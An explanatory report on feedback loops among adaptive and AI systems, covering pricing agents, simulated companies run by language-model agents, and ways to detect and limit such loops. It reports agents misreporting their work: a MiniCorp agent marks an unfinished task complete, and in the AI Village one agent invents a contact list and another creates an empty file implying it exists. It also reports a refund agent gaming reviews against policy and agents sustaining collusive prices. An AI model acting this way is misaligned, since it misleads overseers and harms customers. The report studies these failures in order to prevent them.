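Changing what the agents earn can have a larger effect than warning them. In Garra's experiment, the first instructions produced an average price 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A penalty for prices that stayed above the competitive level, deducted from the profits the agents saw, reduced it to 8%. The agents did not know the penalty formula and showed no clear sign of recognizing the penalty. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

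Outside an experiment, a regulator or court would have to impose such a penalty, because neither seller gains by penalizing itself. Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement between companies, and two programs that only react to posted prices may never have made one. Enforcers may still expect companies to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

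## Companies run with language-model agents

The pricing agents in the simulated markets could affect each other only through the prices they posted. Agents that work for the same company can also exchange messages, edit the same files and hand each other tasks, so one agent's output can become another's input in many more ways. In three experiments from 2026, researchers put such agents into simulated companies. Most of the failures they recorded were errors passed down a chain or effects of how the work was divided. Only one of the experiments clearly contains a loop between adaptive systems.

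### How an agent changes while its model stays fixed

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with software around it that repeatedly plans what to do next, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome. At each step the model has only its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the text it receives, so anything that changes the text can change what the agent does.

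In a company, that text can change in at least four ways. An agent may save notes about earlier cases and read them again later. It may consult a shared document, such as a customer database, that other agents also edit. A person or another agent may send it a message. Its instructions may change, for instance when a manager updates a policy or the agent that assigns tasks words them differently. Private notes can give an agent a self-loop, because it reads what it wrote earlier. Shared documents, messages and instructions couple it to other agents.

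Suppose a sales agent requests discounts for customers and an approval agent decides on them. The approval agent has instructions to accept "normal" discounts, so it checks the shared sales records and accepts anything up to two percentage points above last month's average. The sales agent has recorded in its notes that requests for two points above the average always succeed. If it always requests that much, an average that starts at 10% rises to 12% after one month and 22% after six.

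Each approval was reasonable given the records at the time. If the owners had told the approval agent that "normal" means 10%, no discount could have exceeded 12%. Freezing the sales agent's requests at 12% would also have stopped the rise, so this is a loop between two systems, connected by the sales records. Nobody has retrained either model, so an engineer who compared them with their versions from six months earlier would find no difference. The change is in a saved note and a table of past sales.

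### A discount that nobody had approved

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated company workflows to study failures that arise between agents. They ran each workflow with ten models. The main experiments included 1,020 runs, and additional experiments included 138.

In one case the researchers trace through a workflow for discount requests, a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support 18%, although the pricing committee hasn't approved it. A later summary leaves out that caveat. The customer database then lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved.

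In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or only submitted it for approval. Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. The error rate varied widely by model, from one wrong final email in 15 with Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2.

The intermediate documents show where the meaning changed. Of the first 146 deal summaries, 137 misstated how certain a statement was, but only 3 misstated the decision. In the database, 43 of 150 entries gave the wrong decision status. The summaries apparently left out the doubt, so whichever agent filled in the status field had to choose a value without that information.

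Adding another agent to check the work may help less than expected if the agents make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Within one pass through the workflow, this error only passes down a chain, since freezing the final email would not change the earlier documents. But the workflow runs a second time, and on that pass 38 of 96 deal summaries gave the wrong decision status, compared with 3 of 146 on the first. If the second summaries drew on database entries from the first pass, the error had returned to a role that initially made few such mistakes, which would be the start of a loop. Two passes are too few to tell whether the error would keep growing. The share of database entries that were wrong rose only slightly, from 29% to 32%.

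#### The other four workflows

| Workflow | What went wrong | Runs affected | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Payments to one customer together exceeded a shared limit | 47 of 60 | Separate decisions that add up |
| Incident review | Reviewers repeated a powerful colleague's false claim | 24 of 120 | Effect of roles |
| Data request | Restricted information reached someone without permission | 70 of 90 | Chain |
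| Contract review | The work went to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 | Effect of how tasks are assigned |

The compensation workflow can fail without any agent making a false statement. Five service agents deal with the same customer one after another, and each may pay a small amount without asking the finance agent. Their combined payments can exceed the shared limit of $40 per quarter, just as the two controllers together overcorrected when each corrected the whole gap. The agents could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they did so less often and paid more. This would become a feedback loop if the customer noticed that every new contact brings money and got in touch more often, but the number of broken limits doesn't show whether this happened.

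The incident workflow tests the effect of rank. Reviewers investigate a fault with an internal cause while a colleague blames an outside vendor. The reviewers' published report blamed the vendor in 2 of 120 runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 24 when the colleague was a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer pieces of evidence when the vice-president made the claim. A follow-up with 48 runs tested title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title alone did not raise it, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.07).

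The data request resembles the invoice chain more closely. Across the 90 runs, a specialist agent disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the agent that relayed its answers passed the information on 70 times. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did.

These rates are not estimates of how often real companies have such failures, because the researchers designed each workflow to bring out a particular one. Each run is also separate, so the agents don't accumulate notes over months as they might in a real office. The experiments are better evidence about what causes the failures. After the researchers changed the workflows, for example by sending the requester's permissions along with each data request, the targeted failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, all three in the discount workflow. But they tested these repairs with only one model,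 and an automatic audit still reported 30 other findings, mostly different failures in the same workflows.

### Groups that stop writing to the objector

A group can also behave differently from a single agent because of how it divides a task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same 12 tasks to groups and to single agents running the same model.

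In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client who wants, for example, to increase a regional bank's profits. Each scenario is based on conduct that a US federal agency took action against, such as discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email each other. In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coding agents. One program recommends news articles, and false articles attract more views. The other decides, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

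A language model scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for adherence to the constitution, the published guidelines that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on adherence, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfect adherence, but 78% of the adherence gap remained after the researchers removed all refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave the single agents' work an average ethics rating of 0.72, compared with 0.38 for the groups' work.

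Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. First, an agent with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, rarely considered the ethics of the whole proposal, whereas a single agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, agents who raised concerns had little influence. Other agents ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and continued working with those who cooperated.

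In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap between groups and single agents.

Roles explain most of this. Dropping the objectors from the mailing list could also create a reinforcing loop within a run, because the remaining emails would contain fewer concerns and the next agent to raise one would stand out more. To test this, the researchers would have to keep the objectors on the list and compare the results. They report what happened to the objectors but don't report such a test.

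The result also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the adherence gap fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to about 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because groups and single agents improved by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but two GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence both in groups and alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. By contrast, the gap changed little across 90 consultancies with different sizes and reporting lines.

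Five of the eight researchers work for Anthropic. The main finding is more credible because it is awkward for the company, but outsiders should try to replicate the improvement from one Claude model to the next.

### An online shop in a market that reacts

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest loop, in a simulated online shop. Agents based on GPT-5.6-Sol hold permanent jobs, including chief executive, supply lead, demand lead and quality engineer. Each week they read the shop's business data, write to each other and propose actions. The chief executive accepts or rejects the proposals, and the accepted ones take effect the following week. Meanwhile, simulated competitors adjust their prices and advertising.

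A search engine ranks products partly by their recent sales. Higher sales improve a product's rank, so more customers see it and buy it. In one test of the market, the researchers cut prices by 20% for four weeks and then restored them. Sales rose by 71% during the discount and were still 31% above normal over the next four weeks. When a product was out of stock for two weeks, most of the resulting loss in sales came after it was available again.

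The researchers set the ranking rule, so these tests show only that the simulated market behaves plausibly. The loop matters for the agents when the shop launches a new product. Without past sales, the product ranks low and its first advertisements bring in little money. An agent that judges advertising by this week's return will stop paying for it, and few shoppers will see the product, which will seem to confirm that advertising doesn't work.

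Zeng and colleagues ran the shop twice for 26 weeks from the same starting point. In one run, they told the chief executive and the advertising and finance agents to tolerate early losses so they could learn about the market and build later sales. In the other, the agents received no such advice.

| | With long-term advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
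| Revenue | about $31,000 | less than $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | -$7 |

The search engine changes its ranking in response to sales, and the agents change their spending in response to the results, so both are adaptive systems. Advertising could improve the product's later search position only because the ranking was not fixed. The same reinforcing loop can keep a product invisible or help it grow, and here a few sentences of instructions decided which. However, two runs are limited evidence for such a large effect, and the profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and general costs.

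The advice happened to help the shop. An instruction to pursue growth despite losses could just as easily make agents keep spending on a product nobody wants, because they would no longer treat bad early results as a reason to stop.

#### Work that arrives from elsewhere

Of 30,248 tasks in the simulation, 58% were left over from the previous week, 31% came from a colleague's message, and only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. An agent's work therefore depended mostly on what it and its colleagues had already left in the queue. This is strong coupling, but a busy, well-run office might have similar figures.

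Some of this coupling was useful. In one case, six products were switched off in the shop as out of stock although they were available. The supply lead noticed but could not switch them back on, so it wrote to the demand lead, which could. The agents were also tested on ten kinds of sudden problem, with two runs of each. In 11 of the 20 runs, they proposed the expected action and the chief executive accepted it. In another four, they did part of what was needed.

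A similar exchange failed when the supply lead found 19 products that were on sale without any stock and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent detailed, data-filled replies that never addressed the request, then marked the task as complete with all 19 products still on sale. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive behaviour. The behaviour was outside the demand lead's assigned duties, but it was a failed handoff between the agent that saw the problem and the agent with the authority to fix it, not a feedback loop. The false entry in the task record could mislead anyone who relied on it later.

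The agents also started rewriting product titles without being told to. One of them noticed that searches such as "45w power adapter fast charge for pixel 9" led to many purchases, and added similar words to a charger's title. The product rose in the search results, and its weekly sales grew from 91 to 189 at the same price. This forms a loop with the search engine, because the next search reports reflect the new title. Sales may have risen partly for other reasons, since the paper gives only the figures before and after the change. The simulator can replay the same week with a different decision, so a run with the old title would be an easy check.

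### Shared terms that part from the facts

An organization can also go wrong slowly, without any single bad decision or false document. The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and published under the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, calls this *shared-understanding drift*. As agents in a shared environment keep adapting to each other, their vocabulary, conventions and ways of treating files gradually diverge from the facts or from what their owners wanted, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

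Reid and colleagues distinguish this drift from a cascading failure, which begins with one agent's error, and from false consensus, in which agents jointly settle on a wrong conclusion. Drift involves neither. In the invented discount example, nobody records a false number. Each agent judges what is "normal" from the other's recent behaviour, and after six months "normal" means a discount the owners would have rejected.

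The report describes two routes. In one, the agents' interpretation of a task moves away from what the owner meant, as in the discount example. In the other, a false statement or invented file enters the shared environment and other agents begin to treat it as real. The second route starts with an obvious error, so it doesn't fit the report's definition well.

The only worked example follows the second route. It comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and lasting memory, and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list and did not point out that the list was missing. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.

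The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search when a person ended it.

One invention started a cascade, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, but what followed looks more like a loop. The empty file made the list seem real, so the agents searched for it, and their messages and notes about the search presumably gave them further reason to believe the list existed. Without the empty file and the saved notes, a correction from a person might have been enough. Running the agents on models from different companies did not prevent the problem.

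This single incident occurred in an experiment rather than a company, and it isn't a pure case of drift. The report gives no figures for how often drift occurs or how far it goes. It notes that existing tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer from others, but not how firmly it keeps that answer afterwards. The mechanism is plausible, and the discount example shows that it needs only two simple rules. But Reid and colleagues offer no measured case in which valid reasoning alone moved a group of agents away from the facts. Their proposed controls, such as regularly checking shared facts against an outside source, would be sensible even if such cases were rare.

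### Two incidents reported by CNBC

Accounts from real companies are scarcer and much less detailed. Two come from a CNBC article that other outlets have retold. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits the article to Barbara Booth, and Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates it to March 1, 2026.

In the first, an unnamed drinks maker introduced holiday labels that its AI system did not recognize. According to Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, the system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, resulting in hundreds of thousands of extra cans. The story comes from John Bruggeman, head of information security at the technology company CBTS.

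If the extra cans had the same labels, the system would have misread them too and ordered even more, creating a reinforcing self-loop through the factory, but if it just kept misreading the same cans, there was no loop. It is unclear from the account which happened. The account includes only one AI system and no evidence that the production equipment adapted rather than just carrying out the orders.

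In the second incident, a customer-service agent began approving refunds that broke company policy. It had received positive reviews after such refunds, so it started to aim for good reviews instead of following the policy. Reviews were a proxy for good service, but the agent could improve them by granting refunds.

Știrile ProTV and Future Humanism both credit IBM with discovering this case, but the agent may not have worked for IBM. Știrile ProTV doesn't name the company that paid the refunds, give the amounts, or explain how the reviews reached the agent. They may have been in its notes or instructions, or someone may have used them to retrain the model.

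The refund story describes a feedback loop in which a generous refund leads to a good review, which makes the next generous refund more likely. The loop runs through the customers and needs only one adaptive system, so it is a self-loop. It would have included a second adaptive system if, for example, a program that assigns customers to agents had sent more of them to the agent with the best reviews, but the story mentions no such program.

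## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The clearest loop in the simulated companies ran through a search engine that the online shop did not own. Most of the six cases also involve systems with different owners. The exceptions are the data-centre and hospital loops, where all the systems have a single owner.

| Case | What adapts | What couples the systems | Form of the result | Speed | One owner? | Main evidence |
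|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | A load balancer's split of traffic; the share of requests that servers reject | Processor use per request | Runaway to a lopsided split; oscillation in a related case | Minutes | Yes | Teaching example; incident reports for related loops |
| Hospitals | Risk models, through retraining | Patients' records | Loss of accuracy | Months or years | Yes | Simulation of separate links |
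| Card payments | A merchant's fraud screen; a bank's approval model | Fraud that reaches the bank; payments it approves | Lost honest sales, possibly a ratchet | Weeks | No | Company data; a field test that left out the loop |
| Medical claims | Hospitals' notes and codes; insurers' reviews and rates | Codes on claims | Ratchet in documentation | Months or years | No | Field studies of the first half |
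| Prices | Each seller's price | Posted prices | Runaway (fly book); stable but unwanted level (learning programs) | A day per round (fly book); hundreds of rounds or far more (learning programs) | No | Incident, simulations and a field study |
| Company agents | Agents' advertising; a search engine's ranking | Product sales | A product that takes off or stays invisible | Weeks | No | Simulation with two runs |

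The evidence is generally better for fast loops, probably because they are easier to document. When a region fills up in ten minutes, an engineer can find the cause and the effect in the same morning's logs. The effects of a hospital model are harder to trace because the patients, staff and treatments may all change between retrainings. Slow loops may therefore be more common than the incident reports suggest, though they may also be rare.

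Of the six cases, the fly book is the only real incident with a publicly recorded loop gain. It also involved the simplest programs, each doing one multiplication a day. For card payments and medical claims, researchers have measured only parts of the loop.

A loop can form even when the systems have the same owner. Google says no one had examined Dressy's load balancer and load shedding "as one unified load management system."

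### Four recurring causes

In the data-centre case, one system alters a proxy measure that another relies on. Dressy is the clearest example, because load shedding changed what processor use per request meant. The gaming platform's cluster manager had a similar problem when overloaded servers missed their heartbeats. The online shop also fits, because an agent that judges advertising by this week's return relies on a figure that the search engine's ranking has already affected. But this cause explains few of the other failures in the simulated companies, where most failures were chains or resulted from how the work was divided.

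Training data shaped by another model's actions explains the hospital case well, although nobody has simulated the full loop between two retrained models. It explains card payments in one direction, because the bank removes some fraud before the merchant's model can learn from it. In the other direction, the bank reacts to the merchant's record and the merchant reacts to the bank. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* criticizes conventional fraud systems for ignoring these later decisions by banks and reviewers.

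The fly book case had a different cause. The two programs' targets could not both be met, because one seller's rule was to be slightly cheaper than the other, and the other's rule was to be about 27% more expensive than the first. Only a price of zero satisfies both rules, so at any other price at least one program would make another change at its next turn. The invented detector and reviewer had the same problem, since no threshold could make the confirmed share both 25% and 20%.

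Conflicting targets explain the medical claims case less fully. Hospitals want fuller notes to bring in more money, while insurers want to keep spending within their forecasts. But people set most of the thresholds and can renegotiate them, and part of the dispute is about which code is correct. A better record could settle that part without either side giving up its target.

The stable high prices come from each seller taking its rival's reactions into account, keeping its price high because a cut would lead the rival to cut too. The booksellers' programs reacted to each other's prices, but neither rule accounted for how the other would respond. Some of the learning programs don't fit this explanation well either. Two copies of UCB kept prices high without using the rival's past prices, and Gemini agents seldom answered a price cut with one of their own.

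These causes overlap. A hospital's training records are also a kind of proxy, because they stand in for what would happen to patients under usual care. In both the proxy and training-data cases, the system acts on inaccurate information, and more accurate measurement could weaken the loop. Better measurement would not have helped the booksellers, because their programs read each other's prices correctly.

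The list is also incomplete. The two controllers in the worked model had the same target and measured the gap accurately, but they still failed because their combined correction was too large.

### Does "emergent" only mean "unexpected"?

Mogul used "emergent" for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of a system's components. One objection is that this definition describes what engineers know rather than the system itself. If so, the failures in the six cases are ordinary design faults that happen to involve more than one component.

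Rushby largely agrees. He asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, and answers "Probably the latter". *Emergent Misbehavior* (Rushby, 2013), another version of his slides, contains the same passage, so the argument is much older than companies run with language-model agents.

Rushby calls a property *resultant* when it follows straightforwardly from the parts, and says that properties are emergent only until someone learns to explain them. His example is a traffic jam, which looks emergent in a model where every car drives at its own speed. If the model also includes a rule that faster cars can't overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake, the jam follows from how the cars behave. He attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of what the whole system must do, how each component can behave, or how the components can interact.

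He still expects such misbehaviour to be widespread, because engineers build systems from components they don't fully understand. He also concedes that in a sufficiently complicated system it may be useful to treat these failures as different in kind from the usual ones.

Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, reject the idea that emergence depends on surprise. For them, a phenomenon is emergent if explaining it requires concepts that don't apply to the isolated parts, whatever the observer knows. (Rushby's slides credit Kopetz with help, so the two positions developed in close contact.)

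Whether deadlock in a booking system counts as emergent depends on the definition. Suppose one process reserves the payment record and then the seat, while another reserves the seat and then the payment record. If each gets its first item, both wait forever for the other to finish. Programmers were baffled when computers first halted this way, but they had a full explanation by about 1970, and students now learn how to avoid it. By Rushby's account, deadlock stopped being emergent once people understood it, but by Kopetz and colleagues' definition it still is, because a process that runs alone never gets stuck this way.

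Part of the dispute is therefore about what terms mean. Kopetz and colleagues treat foreseeability as a separate question and sort emergent behaviour by whether it is expected and whether it is harmful. Engineers make progress by learning to expect harmful behaviour that was previously unexpected, as they did with deadlock. Even then, they may be able to explain a failure but not predict when it will happen.

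#### A classification by feedback

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classify emergent behaviour by its feedback structure. They adopt four types from earlier work by Jochen Fromm:

- Type I has no feedback from the whole to its parts. A mechanical clock is an example.
- Type II has such feedback, which can be stable or unstable.
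- Type III has many feedback loops at once, as on a social media platform.
- Type IV creates entirely new kinds of system, such as life, and the study sets it aside.

Language models that learn from web pages containing earlier models' errors are an example of Type II. The quality of both the web and the models can hold steady if people correct the errors, but may decline if programs collect the text unchecked.

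Darius and colleagues say that the type indicates what form of effect to expect, though not the effect itself. But feedback structure alone doesn't reliably indicate even the form, since one controller can settle while another with the same structure produces growing swings, depending on the loop gain. Stability is also a poor guide to harm. The study treats the unstable form of Type II as a potential source of systemic risk, but learning programs can hold prices at a stable level that costs customers money.

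The study also lists 17 risks in seven categories, and these match the cases better. "Collective quality deterioration" describes models that spoil each other's training data, as in hospitals. "Tacit collusion" describes the high prices. "Initial signal propagation", in which a system reinforces early and possibly mistaken decisions, fits the new product that stayed invisible after weak first sales. In "strategic misalignment", each agent adapts sensibly to a pattern and so strengthens it, which is close to what may happen between hospitals and insurers.

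Dressy fits "lack of system-level safety", but so does almost any other failure, because this category covers any bad outcome in a system of individually safe agents. The categories also follow different principles, since some are defined by when a problem appears and others by what the agents share. The list is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. Darius and colleagues took the risks from published research and two imagined scenarios, and they acknowledge that the list is not comprehensive.

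### Could anyone have predicted the result?

One way to test these views is to ask whether someone who knew both systems' specifications could have predicted what they would do together.

An engineer with the specifications for Dressy's load shedding and load balancer could have worked out on paper that region A would falsely appear more efficient as requests increased. Load shedding holds the region's processor use at 80%, and the load balancer divides processor use by the number of requests the region receives. Each request therefore appears to use 0.67 percentage points of capacity at 120 requests per second, 0.33 at 240 and 0.20 at 400. Predicting which region would fill up first would also have required a traffic forecast.

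This supports Rushby, because the failure came from an interaction that nobody had considered. Whether the failure is emergent under Kopetz and colleagues' definition is less clear. The load balancer divides traffic among regions every day, so describing a lopsided split hardly requires a new concept. But they count a network collapse caused by resent messages as emergent because it is novel compared with normal operation, and by that standard Dressy's failure is emergent too. In the Fraunhofer classification, Dressy had an unstable Type II system. That label would have been a good reason to look for a loop, but an engineer would have had to find the loop before applying the label.

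Pricing agents built on language models are harder to predict. An economist who had both agents' instructions, both models and the formula for customer demand could predict that prices might stay high, because retaliation can make a price cut less profitable than keeping the price high. But the economist would have to run the agents to find the actual price. Even with the same instructions, agents based on different models ended at different prices, and individual runs varied widely.

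Philosophers call this *weak emergence*, meaning that the behaviour of the whole can be worked out from its parts, but only by simulation. Rushby suspects that the term just names behaviour that current theories can't explain. That may be true, but the need for simulation matters to a company. Dressy's engineers only had to read two specifications together, while a seller would have to test its agent against its rival's, which it normally doesn't have.

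The same obstacle affects most loops between organizations. Kopetz and colleagues say that analysts of the 2010 flash crash had neither the trading programs' specifications nor a precise record of the order of events. They consider the crash explainable in principle, but six years later nobody had been able to reconstruct it. A merchant similarly lacks information about a bank's approval model, and not through carelessness.

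Paz (2025), in the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and argues that more knowledge would not be enough to fix rules that sort AI systems by risk. Paz says that companies reorganize in response to such rules, so the harm moves elsewhere, and calls the rules' failure "ontological" rather than a lack of information. The paper does not test this argument.

The medical claims case partly supports this argument. Someone who knew how a hospital's coding tool worked and where an insurer set its review cut-off could probably predict next month's payments. A prediction for next year would be much less reliable, because managers on both sides may change their systems in response to each other. But not knowing how those managers will respond is still ignorance, so the example doesn't establish that this is a different kind of failure.

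### Whose design, and whose interests?

The cases differ in whose design the fault departs from. Often every component meets its own specification. The booksellers' programs multiplied correctly, and Dressy's servers rejected requests exactly when they should have. The hospital models are a borderline case, because the retraining procedure works as specified but may produce a model less accurate than the one the hospital approved. Only some of the company agents clearly broke their instructions, such as the customer-service agent whose refunds violated company policy.

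In the Dressy case, the combined system did depart from its owner's intention. The company had installed both tools to keep its app available, but together they made it fail for many customers. The phrase "ordinary design fault at the level of the whole" is accurate here because one company was responsible for the combined system and wanted a different result.

When the systems belong to different organizations, each owner has only its own aims, and there may be no intended design for the whole. The fly book's price suited neither seller, and a merchant and a bank can both lose when their systems refuse honest buyers. In medical claims, however, the higher payments that an insurer sees as a fault may be why a hospital bought its coding software.

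A system can also satisfy its owners while harming other people. Darius and colleagues imagine a welfare office whose programs label some applicants as high-risk and share the label with other departments. These applicants face more checks and delays, so they apply for help less often. The programs treat this as a fall in need, and the office reduces its budget. Officials see that everyone followed the procedure and conclude that the system is fair. The scenario is speculative but draws on real disputes, such as the court case over SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system.

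The stable high prices are a simpler example, because both programs follow their instructions and both sellers earn more. Rushby classes faults that remain even when every component passes its tests as *unanticipated requirements*, meaning properties of the whole system that nobody thought to check. For Dressy, one such requirement would be that requests go to a region that can answer them, and the engineers would surely have added it if someone had suggested it. The sellers' specifications also lack a limit on what customers pay, but ignorance doesn't explain the omission, since both sellers could understand exactly how their programs keep prices high and still choose to leave them running.

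## How to find such a loop and limit it

The tests that companies run before releasing a system often miss harmful loops. A typical test replays past cases and compares the system's output with what happened. Those cases date from before the system was running, so they contain none of the reactions it will cause.

### Why tests before release miss the loop

Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between a system's results on past data and its results in use the *train-test-deploy gap*. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation programs have learned to make phantom bookings so that more of their users get a table. The restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. The restaurants are fully booked, but tables sit empty and hundreds of people can't get in. Each reservation program could have passed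 a test on earlier bookings, because few of those would have been phantom ones.

Engineers often model the world as having fixed probabilities for what follows each action. After release, people, organizations and other programs adapt to the system, which changes those probabilities. A *static* test uses the same cases whatever the system does, while a *dynamic* test includes other parties that respond to the system. Adding more past cases to a static test makes the result more precise but doesn't account for these changes.

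In the invented example, suppose engineers test the detector on the assumption that the reviewer will keep its first-day standard. They will expect 400 confirmed cases in every round, but in use the number falls to zero.

Engineers could try to predict how others will adapt and include those predictions in the test. Trivedi and colleagues see three obstacles. Nobody has data on reactions to a system that has never run at scale, people may change their behaviour because they know a system is predicting it, and there are soon too many possible combinations of reactions to model. These obstacles are serious for a seller facing unknown rivals but matter less inside one company, where engineers can read the other program's rule or run a copy of it.

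Trivedi and colleagues also argue that more capable systems widen the gap, because they exploit past patterns more heavily and give others more reason to adapt. This is plausible, but the argument is theoretical.

### Five steps for finding a loop

The search can begin with a list of what each system reads and who can alter it. For the detector and the reviewer, the list is short:

| System | What it reads | What can alter that |
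|---|---|---|
| Detector | The share of its flags that the reviewer confirms | The reviewer's cut-off |
| Reviewer | The scores of the flagged cases | The detector's threshold |

The detector's row leads to the reviewer, and the reviewer's row leads back to the detector, so a loop is possible. The list must include effects that pass through people, such as those between a hospital's risk models. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a large organization would probably start with systems that serve the same customers, patients or machines. For language-model agents, Reid and colleagues recommend mapping how information flows between them, which could reveal unplanned connections.

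Each team should then record its threshold as well as its target rate. The detector's confirmed share is 20% in every round, so the loop is visible in its threshold but not in that share. If the reviewer had a fixed standard, the first three steps in the detector's threshold would shrink from 0.010 to 0.008 and 0.006. With the quota, all three are 0.010, so three rounds of records are enough to suspect a loop. It also helps to record a number that neither team is targeting, such as confirmed cases as a share of all cases received. Google similarly advises engineers to monitor the points where their load-management tools interact.

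Records show that a system's settings are moving but not why, so the next step is to freeze one system and see whether the other settles. Suppose that after ten rounds, when the detector's threshold has reached 0.90, the company freezes the reviewer's cut-off at its original 0.96. The detector lowers its threshold to 0.87, then to about 0.86 and 0.85, and settles at 0.84. The company then reverses the test by freezing the detector at 0.84 and letting the reviewer apply its quota again. The reviewer's cut-off rises to 0.968 and stays there. Each system settles only when the other is frozen, which points to a loop between them. If the detector had kept moving while the reviewer was frozen, the cause would have been the detector's own rule, a self-loop or the cases themselves.

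The freezing test has practical limits. The detector needs five or six rounds to come close to 0.84, which takes a week if it adjusts every night but well over a year if it adjusts every quarter. A fraud screen may miss new kinds of fraud while it is frozen. Some loops, like the retry storms in data centres, appear only under heavy load, so freezing a system on a quiet day would not reveal them. A seller can freeze its own prices and watch a rival's, but it can't freeze the rival's program. The closest thing to a field trial is the shutdown of automatic failover during the AWS outage, but that was an emergency measure taken alongside other repairs.

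A holdout can show how much the loop has changed the outcome. Suppose in every round a person judges 100 randomly chosen cases by the original standard, whatever the detector and reviewer decide. On average, 4 of the 100 are real problems. By the tenth round, the two programs confirm only 2% of all cases, while the holdout still averages 4%. One round is too small a sample because the count will often be off by two. Over ten rounds, the person should find about 40 problems, give or take 6, which is enough to rule out a rate of 2%.

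This holdout takes only staff time, because reviewing an extra case harms nobody. In a hospital, however, a holdout may withhold useful treatment. In the earlier example, alerts cut the risk of kidney injury from 40% to 20%, so withholding them from 100 such patients would lead to about 20 more injuries. A holdout is easier to justify while a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. The hospital can avoid this harm by recording which patients a prediction affected, but it must then estimate what would have happened without the alert.

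A hospital needs four groups of patients to measure the effects of a kidney model and a mortality model used together: one with no alerts, one with only the kidney alerts, one with only the mortality alerts, and one with both. If it withheld only the kidney alerts, the mortality model would still affect its comparison group.

The last step is to simulate the systems together, using the rules and reactions that the earlier steps revealed. For a new system, simulation is also the only way to look for loops before release. Reid and colleagues recommend that engineers start with a few agents that can each take only a few actions, then add more as they gain confidence. They also suggest injecting faults, such as a delayed answer or a corrupted file, to see whether the whole system keeps the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. Engineers should vary the size of these faults, since some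 loops, like the waiting line in the data-centre model, persist only after a large disturbance.

Simulation takes a lot of resources because the number of possible states grows quickly with each added agent, and identical starts can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues also warn that simplified simulations differ widely from what happens in use. If the other system belongs to another company, they suggest testing against plausible substitutes, such as copies of one's own agent, but consider this less valid than a joint test. The pricing experiments support their caution, because mixed groups of agents often set different prices from groups of copies.

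Trivedi and colleagues set a higher standard for such tests, and they know of no existing method that fully meets it. The simulated counterparts should adapt strategically and in ways that match real ones, the designers should specify what kind of stable outcome they are measuring, and the scores should be comparable across runs.

### Six ways to limit a loop

Once a company has found a loop, the right remedy depends on the cause. This table shows the detector and reviewer after 20 rounds with 10,000 cases each:

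| Change | Detector's threshold | Cases confirmed per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reviewer's cut-off fixed at 0.96 | 0.84 | 400 |
| Detector's threshold capped at 0.90 | 0.90 | 200 |
| Reviewer updates its cut-off only every ten rounds | 0.87 | about 320 |

#### Fixed reference standards

A fixed standard removes one link of the loop. The reviewer stops responding to the detector, so the detector's own correction works again. Language-model agents can have fixed standards too. Reid and colleagues suggest defining key terms in an agent's instructions. In the invented discount case, those terms would include "normal".

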